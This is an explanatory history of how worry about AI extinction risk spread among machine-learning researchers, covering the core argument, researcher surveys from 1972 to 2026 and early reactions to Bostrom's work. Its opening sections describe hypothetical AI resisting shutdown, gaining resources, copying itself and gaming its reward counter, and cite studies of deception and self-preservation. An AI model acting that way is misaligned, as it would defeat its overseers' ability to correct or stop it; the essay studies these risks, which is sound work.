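# How concern about advanced AI spread among machine-learning researchers

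## The warning, the researchers it was meant for, and the four stages of uptake

Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists have warned that machines more capable than people might escape human control. Today the warning is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Extinction risk is the chance of either outcome. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI, including extinction.

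For decades, most of the people who took the warning about advanced AI seriously were outside machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the field mostly ignored the warning, and some who noticed it laughed. Between about 2014 and 2026, leading machine-learning researchers began to argue about it in public, and some came to believe it.

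### The argument

Stripped down, the argument has four steps:

1. AI systems may come to surpass people at most intellectual work.
2. The goals such a system pursues may differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. A capable system with almost any goal would have reason to resist correction, since it achieves nothing once people switch it off.
4. If the system is capable enough, people could lose control of it and never get it back.

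In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture from March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) used the harmless-looking example of a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win as many games as it can. If the robot can foresee the results of its actions and picks whichever action leads to the most wins, it will act to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has reason to seek more computing power and make copies of itself on other machines, since both would help it win. This behaviour follows from competent planning toward a goal that leaves out everything else people care about, so nobody needs to program in malice.

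The robot can also go wrong in a less dramatic way. If its makers define success as a high number on an internal counter of games won, the surest way to succeed is to raise the counter directly and never play. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, and small failures are easy to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old place.

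The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which does not settle which ends to pursue. The thesis was his answer to the objection that a machine clever enough to outwit its makers would also be clever enough to see that chess is not worth a fight. Someone who thinks bad goals are likely still has to show it, because the thesis concerns only which combinations are possible and leaves open which goals the training of real systems tends to produce.

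Bostrom also gave the robot's behaviour its usual name, instrumental convergence. This is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, because those means help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already called these tendencies "drives", but said they appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Counteracting them is difficult. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, summarises an analysis by Nate Soares and colleagues of a machine with an off switch. If designers assign too low a value to shutdown, the machine resists it. If they assign too high a value, the machine has reason to provoke them into pressing the switch. If they make the machine exactly indifferent, it has reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown in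 all but the best outcomes.

All of this assumes a machine that chooses its actions to maximise some score. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously work that way, and that it is unclear whether a generally intelligent AI would. Much of the later disagreement is about whether this assumption holds.

Capability would make the outcome permanent. If its owner can still unplug it, a chess robot that resists is only a nuisance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a real loss of control would require a system that is able to undermine human oversight, is inclined to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity; experts disagree on how capable it would have to be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes the possibility that people cede control without any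 machine fighting them for it, which someone can worry about without believing that robots will rebel.

When most machine-learning researchers first met the argument, it had almost no experiments behind it. By 2026 there were some, of middling quality. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the state of the evidence, not a probability. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would carry over to real use, and the systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Three of the six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the restrained verdict is somewhat more credible. Uuk and colleagues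 also hold that weak experiments don't refute the theoretical argument, since the dynamics it describes may appear only in more capable systems. That is fair, but it also means that the experiments so far could not have settled the matter either way.

The four steps rely heavily on "may" and "could", so two researchers can accept all of them and still disagree about whether the outcome is very unlikely or as likely as not.

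### The researchers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, whose proceedings count as formal publications in computer science. The leading conferences are NeurIPS and ICML, which both date from the 1980s, and ICLR, which began in 2013. Surveys of "AI researchers" often sample people who have published at such conferences.

The machine-learning research community grew enormously while the concern was spreading through it. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown* (2025) counts 412 NeurIPS papers in 2014 and 4,036 in 2024, though *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) puts the 2024 figure nearer 4,500. Submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) counts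 20,518 reviewers for the 2025 submissions. A field settles which topics are respectable largely through such reviewers.

The number of papers rose tenfold, so most people publishing at NeurIPS in 2024 almost certainly were not publishing there in 2014. The field's average opinion could therefore move a long way because newcomers arrived with different views, even if no established researcher changed their mind.

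Researchers also divide between universities and companies, but many papers have authors from both. In language processing, one branch of the field, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found at least one industry author on 27.65% of papers. Only 2.68% came from industry authors alone, so nearly all the industry work had academic co-authors. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers leading AI conferences, found that the share of joint papers stayed flat from 2010 to 2017 and then climbed until about 2020 or 2021. When academics hear the warning that AI might end humanity, it therefore often concerns a company that employs one of their co-authors.

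Machine-learning researchers had also recently been wrong about their own subject. Deep learning trains neural networks, layered arrangements of simple computing units with very large numbers of adjustable values. Bao, Lu and Li (2025) recount in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that most of the field had long regarded such networks as impractical to compute and lacking in theoretical elegance. Then in December 2012 a network called AlexNet, presented at NeurIPS, achieved a breakthrough error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Within a few years deep learning dominated the leading conferences. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had worked on neural networks when most of the field dismissed them, became its most prominent figures. All three have taken part in the argument over extinction risk, though they disagree about it.

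Bao and colleagues followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists over 20 years and found that those who had earlier success or belonged to established teams adapted to deep learning more slowly. After 2012, scientists who stayed close to their old topics published more papers but had less citation impact. These findings are a weak guide to how the same people would treat warnings about AI, because deep learning's error rates, which anyone could check, persuaded researchers to adopt it, and in 2014 there was no comparable evidence for the warning.

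### Four stages of uptake

Uptake, the spread of the concern among researchers, has four stages. Awareness means a researcher has heard the argument. Legitimacy means colleagues treat the topic as respectable to study, whether or not they share the worry. Agreement means believing the risk is real enough to matter, and action means responding to the risk, such as by changing research topic, signing a public statement or advising a government.

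Piotr, an invented example, researches speech recognition at a university. In 2014 he reads in a newspaper that Stephen Hawking thinks AI could end the human race. He finds this embarrassing and says so at lunch. At this point he is only aware of the concern.

Three years later, a doctoral student asks to write a thesis on learning systems that find loopholes in the way their designers score them. Piotr agrees to supervise it because the problem is well posed and the experiments are feasible. At a conference, he defends the student's work against a colleague who calls it science fiction. Piotr now considers the topic legitimate, but he still puts the risk of extinction at roughly zero.

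In 2023, a speech recognition researcher spends some weeks using a chatbot that does things he had expected to take another thirty years. He decides that the chance of catastrophe is about 5%, which he considers high. He now agrees with the warning, but he continues his research, signs no statements about the risk, and tells only his wife the figure.

Not everyone passes through the stages in order. Piotr's student may skip agreement and still reach action, by taking a job on a company's safety team because the problems are interesting and the pay is good, without ever having thought extinction likely. Legitimacy shows up in published papers, workshops and grants, and action is often public, but agreement is mostly invisible unless somebody asks. A historian who had only the public record would probably mistake the student for a believer and Piotr for a sceptic.

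### Why "how many are worried?" has no single answer

Whether Piotr counts as worried in 2023 depends on the survey question. He would agree that extinction risk deserves more attention, but not that extinction is likely.

Numerical questions have the same problem. Suppose five of his colleagues put the chance of extinction from AI at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5%, which is the middle answer, not the share of them who are worried. Two of the five put the risk at 10% or more. The mean is 13.2%, more than twice the median, because the 50% answer pulls it up. "Four in five researchers see a risk of extinction" and "most researchers put the risk at 5% or less" would both be accurate headlines about these five people.

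The outcome in the question also matters. Some survey questions cover extinction alone, while others include a permanent loss of control, and definitions of AGI vary. Answers can also be hard to interpret without each person's timeline, the estimate of when AGI will arrive. A researcher who thinks AGI would be very dangerous but expects it in 2150 may give a high number without being worried.

### Before 2012

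The warning is much older than the companies that now build the most capable systems. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so their executives cannot have invented the warning to advertise their products, as some suspect, though they may have used it that way since.

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation, opened the serious discussion of machines that think. Turing admitted, as Burden notes, that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he defended conjecture as a guide to research. Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) could point to existing checkers programs that learned from experience and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of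 training. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. He also described what is now called the alignment problem. If people cannot intervene in a fast machine once it has started, he wrote, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the aim they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

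The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also held that human survival depended on building such a machine early (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge took up Good's idea and named the physical extinction of humanity as a possible result. The astronomer Martin Rees, though worried about many other catastrophes, placed Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it.

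A community formed only after 2000, the year Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute first aimed to build a safe superhuman AI and only later turned to the dangers of anyone building one. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Yudkowsky started the discussion site LessWrong in 2009. The wiki *Timeline of AI safety* names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key early funders and describes the community's close ties to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology. Those ties probably made the subject easier for working scientists to dismiss.

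The separation from mainstream AI was never complete. Shane Legg, who had received a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian counterpart, co-founded DeepMind, and the 2009 edition of the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited Yudkowsky. But these were isolated contacts. When deep learning took off in 2012, the people who had thought longest about losing control of AI still had little to do with the people learning how to build it.

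| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Wiener warns in *Science* about machines that pursue the wrong purpose |
| 1965 | Good describes an "intelligence explosion" |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the Singularity Institute |
| 2008 | Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" appears in conference proceedings |
| 2012 | AlexNet's results start the rise of deep learning |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence* |
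| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a conference on AI's future in Puerto Rico |
| 2016 | Six researchers publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Leading researchers sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk; 28 countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety |
| 2026 | The second International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on loss of control |

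## What surveys show about researchers' opinions, 2012 to 2026

Piotr's private estimate of 5% would have been ordinary. In a large survey of AI researchers in October 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out as badly as human extinction. The median was also 5% in 2016, when far fewer researchers discussed the subject openly.

### The early polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". So, at least when a colleague asked, a large minority of these scientists rated the risk as substantial or worse forty years before the subject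 became respectable.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount Michie's result and report their own poll from 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to suppose that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Later surveys kept this five-way question, with small changes.

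Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses to 549 invitations (31%), and respondents gave the worst outcome an average probability of 18%. That figure is a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general, because 115 of the responses came from conference-goers, who gave higher estimates than the other groups. People who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, which the pair had organised or hosted, averaged 24%, and people who had attended Müller's conference on the philosophy and theory of AI averaged 18%. Respondents among the hundred most-cited living authors in AI averaged 8%, and those from the Greek association for AI averaged 6%. These averages are means, so they aren't directly comparable with the 5% medians of later surveys.

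Some people also refused on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not answered and got three more responses. They compared these three with the earlier responses only on when such machines would arrive, so we can't tell from this check whether people who didn't answer had different views about risk.

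### Surveying the conference authors

For the next survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML conferences, rather than to hand-picked groups. They received 352 replies (21%). Grace leads the work at AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley that has since repeated the survey. The questions concerned a more capable machine than in the previous survey, one that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

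In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an argument by Stuart Russell, the textbook author, that a highly advanced AI will deliver exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Seventy percent thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and about 12% wanted it to give less.

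In late 2019 a partly overlapping team surveyed authors from the 2018 conferences. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, received 524 replies from 2,652 people (20%). Their median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the other surveys. They had changed the definition, asking most respondents to imagine machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts, in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, cautions that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable for this reason. But the new definition may not fully explain the lower median. Zhang and colleagues also gave the old definition to people recontacted from the 2016 survey, and found no significant difference between the two groups in overall optimism. The recontacted group was small, so they could easily have missed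 a modest difference.

The same team reported separately, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. The survey with the lowest estimated chance of disaster therefore also found much more support for safety research than the 2016 survey had. A rising estimate of extinction risk probably doesn't explain the growth in support over those three years.

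AI Impacts returned to the 2016 wording for the next two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors. In October 2023, it contacted authors from six venues and paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

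| Year of survey | People invited | Replies | Extremely bad outcome: median | Extremely bad outcome: mean | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 (21%) | 5% | not reported | 48% |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 (20%) | 2% | not reported | 68% |
| 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 (17%) | 5% | 14% | 68% |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 9% | 70% |

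In the year between the surveys in the last two rows, ChatGPT was released and leading researchers issued their open statements. The mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% in that time, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The wider range of venues in the 2023 sample is unlikely to explain the drop, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that sample answered much like everyone else.

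In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues also asked a random subset how far people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, some must have done so while also believing that people's concerns come largely from misunderstanding.

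AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results. In October 2025 it still promised them soon in the *FAQ* on its methods, but the list of posts on its blog had none in January 2026. The published series therefore stops in 2023, before most of the systems that now shape the debate existed. Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts, which tested how well they knew the arguments, is too different in design to extend the series.

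### Estimates in 2026

The best current figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project, which includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

In the ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, and the median was 10%, according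 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). For 2030, the medians were 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one.

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid future and roughly 30% in the slow one. The median expert also put the chance of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, at 62%. The public's median was 35%.

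The panel's published results don't allow the 2% and the 10% to be combined into one overall risk, which would require weighting each by how likely its future is. *Introducing LEAP*, the project's launch post, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but a reader pointed out that the experts hadn't been asked for that probability. They had predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. The institute corrected its report.

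Leaders of the AI safety community give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security answered a questionnaire and agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%.

Part of the gap arises because the two questions ask about different outcomes. Only the summit's question counts a future in which AI systems permanently run the world and nobody dies, and only the panel's counts an AI-caused disaster that kills a billion people but from which humanity recovers. Most of the gap probably comes from who was polled. People seldom build a career on preventing a catastrophe, or travel to a summit about it, unless they think it fairly likely, so their answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

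The 25% may still be right, since these people have also thought about the question more than most. A 2022 forecasting tournament found the same pattern, with lower estimates. According to Grace and colleagues' summary, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, AI experts at 3% and specialists in existential risk at 4.75%. Such figures can't show how much of the difference comes from knowledge and how much from the kind of person who takes up the subject.

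### Five percent of what?

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median respondent put the probability of human extinction at 5%. This is often misread as meaning that 5% of researchers expect extinction. With a median of 5%, the share who think extinction more likely than not could be anywhere from none to nearly half.

The median is also a poor measure of change. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 50% in 2022. Their median is 5% and their mean is 14%. A year later, the most worried researcher answers 25% and the others give the same answers as before. The median is still 5%, but the mean falls to 9%. These invented answers have the same medians and means as the real ones for 2022 and 2023, although the real shift involved more than one person in five.

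People's preference for round numbers makes the median even less sensitive to changes in opinion. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth of the answers were therefore at least 5% but below 10%, and presumably most of those were exactly 5%. As long as the middle respondent is among those who answered 5%, the median stays at 5%, even if the answers above and below it change considerably.

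A median can jump when the middle respondent falls outside a cluster of identical answers. Grace and colleagues also asked more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question. Asked whether future AI advances would cause this, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, and the median was 5%. Asked whether human inability to control future AI would cause it, 51% did, and the median was 10%. The second median was twice the first, although the share answering 10% or more was only four percentage points higher.

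The higher answer was also for the less likely event. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result is a reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

### What the critics say

Nonresponse is the most serious worry. In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached did not answer. Among those who did, 58% gave a figure of 5% or higher. That share would fall to about 9% of everyone reached if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower figure, and rise to about 94% if all of them would have given 5% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but only evidence about why people did not answer can narrow the range.

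In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, two well-known researchers explained why they didn't take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, and in 2023 authors with over 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average author. This made little difference to the result, because 59% of the highly cited authors who responded gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, almost the same share as everyone else. Among people with 20 or more years in their field,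 the share was 48%.

AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit when asked about extinction. Its best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part to promote the subject, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%.

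This is fairly good evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers flooded the survey. It does less to rule out bias from the absence of people like Dietterich, who don't respond because they find the premise silly. When AI Impacts invited non-respondents to the 2024 survey to give their reasons, twelve did, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to settle the question. If every author answered, a median of 2% or 3% would not be very surprising, but a median of 0.01% would be.

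The indifferent respondents are also a problem for AI Impacts. If people who can't remember ever thinking about the matter give the same 5% as everyone else, the number may not reflect firm beliefs. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. Even the 2023 paper leaves it unclear whether careful thought raises the estimate. On the direct extinction questions, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. But one table shows that 71% of the thoughtful group gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, and another lists what appears to be the same group's median as 5%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

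Dietterich also objects that respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist. A researcher who thinks it never will could put the chance of disaster at 5% under that assumption and still see practically no chance of disaster overall. Many researchers once held that view. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In 2012 and 2013, however, only 7 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents said that the chance of human-level machines would never reach 50%. The AI Impacts surveys also asked about extinction directly, without the assumption, and the medians were similar, so the assumption can't be what keeps the figure high.

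Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, reasonably objected that the questions include no mechanism for extinction. The outcome is also vague, so the 5% figure isn't simply a risk of extinction. AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the 5% concerns literal extinction rather than permanent disempowerment or some other very bad result, and says there are signs that the extinction share is low.

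A subtler objection is that people who answer 5% may mean a far smaller probability. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, some members of the public first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. This addresses rounding, but it is a weaker answer to the possibility that most people have no settled probability for such an event and construct one from whatever scale they are given. AI researchers work with probabilities professionally and may give more stable answers, but nobody seems to have run the experiment on them.

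Finally, some researchers told Scientific American that AI Impacts' funding may have influenced its questions. The group has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. AI Impacts says that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. A better reason to discount the objection is that Zhang and colleagues also had Open Philanthropy funding, and they published the 2% median.

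### Silence or disbelief?

The simplest explanation of the flat 5% is that many researchers were already uneasy in 2016 and kept it to themselves. Half of them gave a figure that most people would find alarming as the chance of a plane crash, but few expressed such concern in public. If each assumed that colleagues would laugh, this was pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but wrongly think that few others do. In that case, researchers would later have come to feel free to voice their concern, and the concern itself would hardly have needed to spread.

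The same numbers fit a field that didn't much believe the warning. Someone can answer 5% because ruling out anything about the distant future seems arrogant, and then not think about it again. A third of the 2016 respondents said they had given little or very little thought to when such machines would arrive, so they weren't hiding a settled opinion. Most respondents also thought Russell's problem was less worth working on than other problems, and together these answers suggest polite indifference more than suppressed alarm.

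The surveys can't show which of these accounts is right, because Grace and colleagues did not ask in 2016 whether respondents had ever voiced a worry or what they thought their colleagues believed. The later surveys also did not follow the same people. More than eleven times as many researchers were invited in 2023 as in 2016, so veterans could have grown more worried while calmer newcomers offset the change, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues did recontact the 2016 respondents, but only 49 gave forecasts that could be matched, and the team used these to track when respondents expected advanced AI to arrive, not how dangerous they thought it would be.

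It is also possible that the subject became more urgent while researchers' silence and disbelief changed little. In 2016, survey respondents expected advanced AI around 2061, but by 2023 they expected it in 2047. A researcher could have believed throughout that such AI, if built, had a 5% chance of causing disaster, and only begun to think the risk worth discussing when the expected date moved closer.

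Other answers did change between 2016 and 2023. The median probability given to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. The share of researchers who put Russell's problem in the top two of five grades of importance rose from 39% to 54%, and support for giving safety research more priority rose from about half to 70%. In terms of the stages of uptake, legitimacy grew more than agreement. Researchers became much readier to treat the danger as a proper subject for research, but their estimates of its size hardly changed.

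Public debate can also change when the median researcher's opinion doesn't. If twenty famous people change their minds and say so, newspapers report it, students ask about it and colleagues feel obliged to reply, but their answers would not visibly change the results of a survey with 2,778 respondents.

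## The first reception, 2012 to 2016

Famous people began to warn about AI in these years. Most of them were famous for something other than machine learning, and researchers often answered their warnings by pointing this out.

### A laboratory in Montreal

In 2013 David Krueger began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors. Only a handful of groups in the world worked on the subject. Krueger already feared that AI might cause human extinction, and he believes he was the second person to enter the field largely for that reason. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to machines replacing people, or hadn't really thought about the risk. He found that a few welcomed being replaced and the rest hadn't really thought about the risk.

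In the first conversation Krueger remembers, over drinks, a labmate asked the group what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would eat the earth, and that what came after that was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. Such an opening would have made almost any argument hard to accept, so their reaction is poor evidence of how they would have received a careful version. But he also noticed that they seemed surprised anyone had a view on the question.

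The longer argument came after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had put the subject in the newspapers. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger, then sent the broadcast and a magazine article to his group's mailing list. Krueger wrote back that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". The thread drew 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio, which was a lot for the head of a leading laboratory. Krueger recalls that Bengio blamed the reported fears on people who read too much science fiction, and argued in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent.

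Krueger, who has spent the years since trying to persuade other researchers of the risk, published this account from memory long after the events. Documents from the time confirm parts of it and show errors in others.

In Popular Science's March 2015 article *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Yoshua Bengio said that what people in his field did worry about was "the fear-mongering that is happening". He feared that it would put off investors and students, and that someone who believed the claims might attack researchers like him.

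Krueger's memory of the magazine article is less accurate. He describes it as a criticism of the open letter on research priorities that the Future of Life Institute issued in January 2015. His email from the thread, which he has since published, mentions an update in which the journalist admits underplaying the institute's interest in superintelligence. The same admission appears at the end of Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). That article calls the institute's letter "remarkably even-handed" and mostly attacks reporters for misrepresenting it. Bengio had signed the letter, as had Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, according to the blog post *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015). Bengio was probably objecting to the headlines more than to safety research.

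Krueger also remembers that almost everyone he talked to mocked him or called him crazy. They may have, but the mockery did not last long. In his email from the thread, he already described the study of these risks as "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". In a 2016 comment on a post by V_V (2016), *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, he reported "tremendous progress" in the field's attitude and said that Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng had all shifted their positions.

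That post was about an interview with Bengio by Knight (2016), *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*. Bengio called current machines "still so stupid" and said that AI was not built to improve itself in the way people feared. Asked whether it was important to think about AI's eventual consequences, he replied, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." He then said that misuse worried him more than computers taking over. V_V concluded that Bengio had joined the sceptics, while Krueger saw significant progress since the previous year's articles. Both were right, because Bengio now treated the subject as legitimate but still didn't agree with the warning. He came to agree with it only years later.

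### The philosopher

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller. His central practical claim was that working out how to control a superintelligent machine might take longer than building one, so people should start on control first. He opened the book with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helper, and put off learning how to tame an owl until they have one.

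Most of the ideas in Bostrom's book had developed among transhumanists on the internet. Khatchadourian (2015), in the *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention*, judged that Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to them. Bostrom told him that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away because they didn't want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things".

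In early 2016 Nick Bostrom spoke at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in Phoenix. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who attended, wrote that May that no speaker in recent memory had been more controversial (Conitzer, 2016, *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*). Some colleagues complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he didn't deserve. Others urged open-mindedness but didn't endorse his ideas. On a panel afterwards Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, got a laugh by saying the talk was "blissfully devoid of any data", though he quickly added that the problem made this unavoidable. Thomas Dietterich, then the association's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea.

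Conitzer traced the hostility to the field's history. Early AI researchers had promised far too much, and more than once they lost funding and respect when their methods failed on real problems. Those who stayed in the field learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, and many in machine learning stopped calling their work AI. A typical course spent part of the first lecture on the philosophical puzzles and then moved on to programs that could play Connect Four. Conitzer had a grant from the Future of Life Institute and was not hostile to the long-term questions himself, but he thought researchers had yet to find a rigorous way to engage with them. Krueger gave much the same explanation in 2023, writing in *Facing AI extinction* that by 2012 most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks and stopped asking what would happen if they achieved the field's original ambition.

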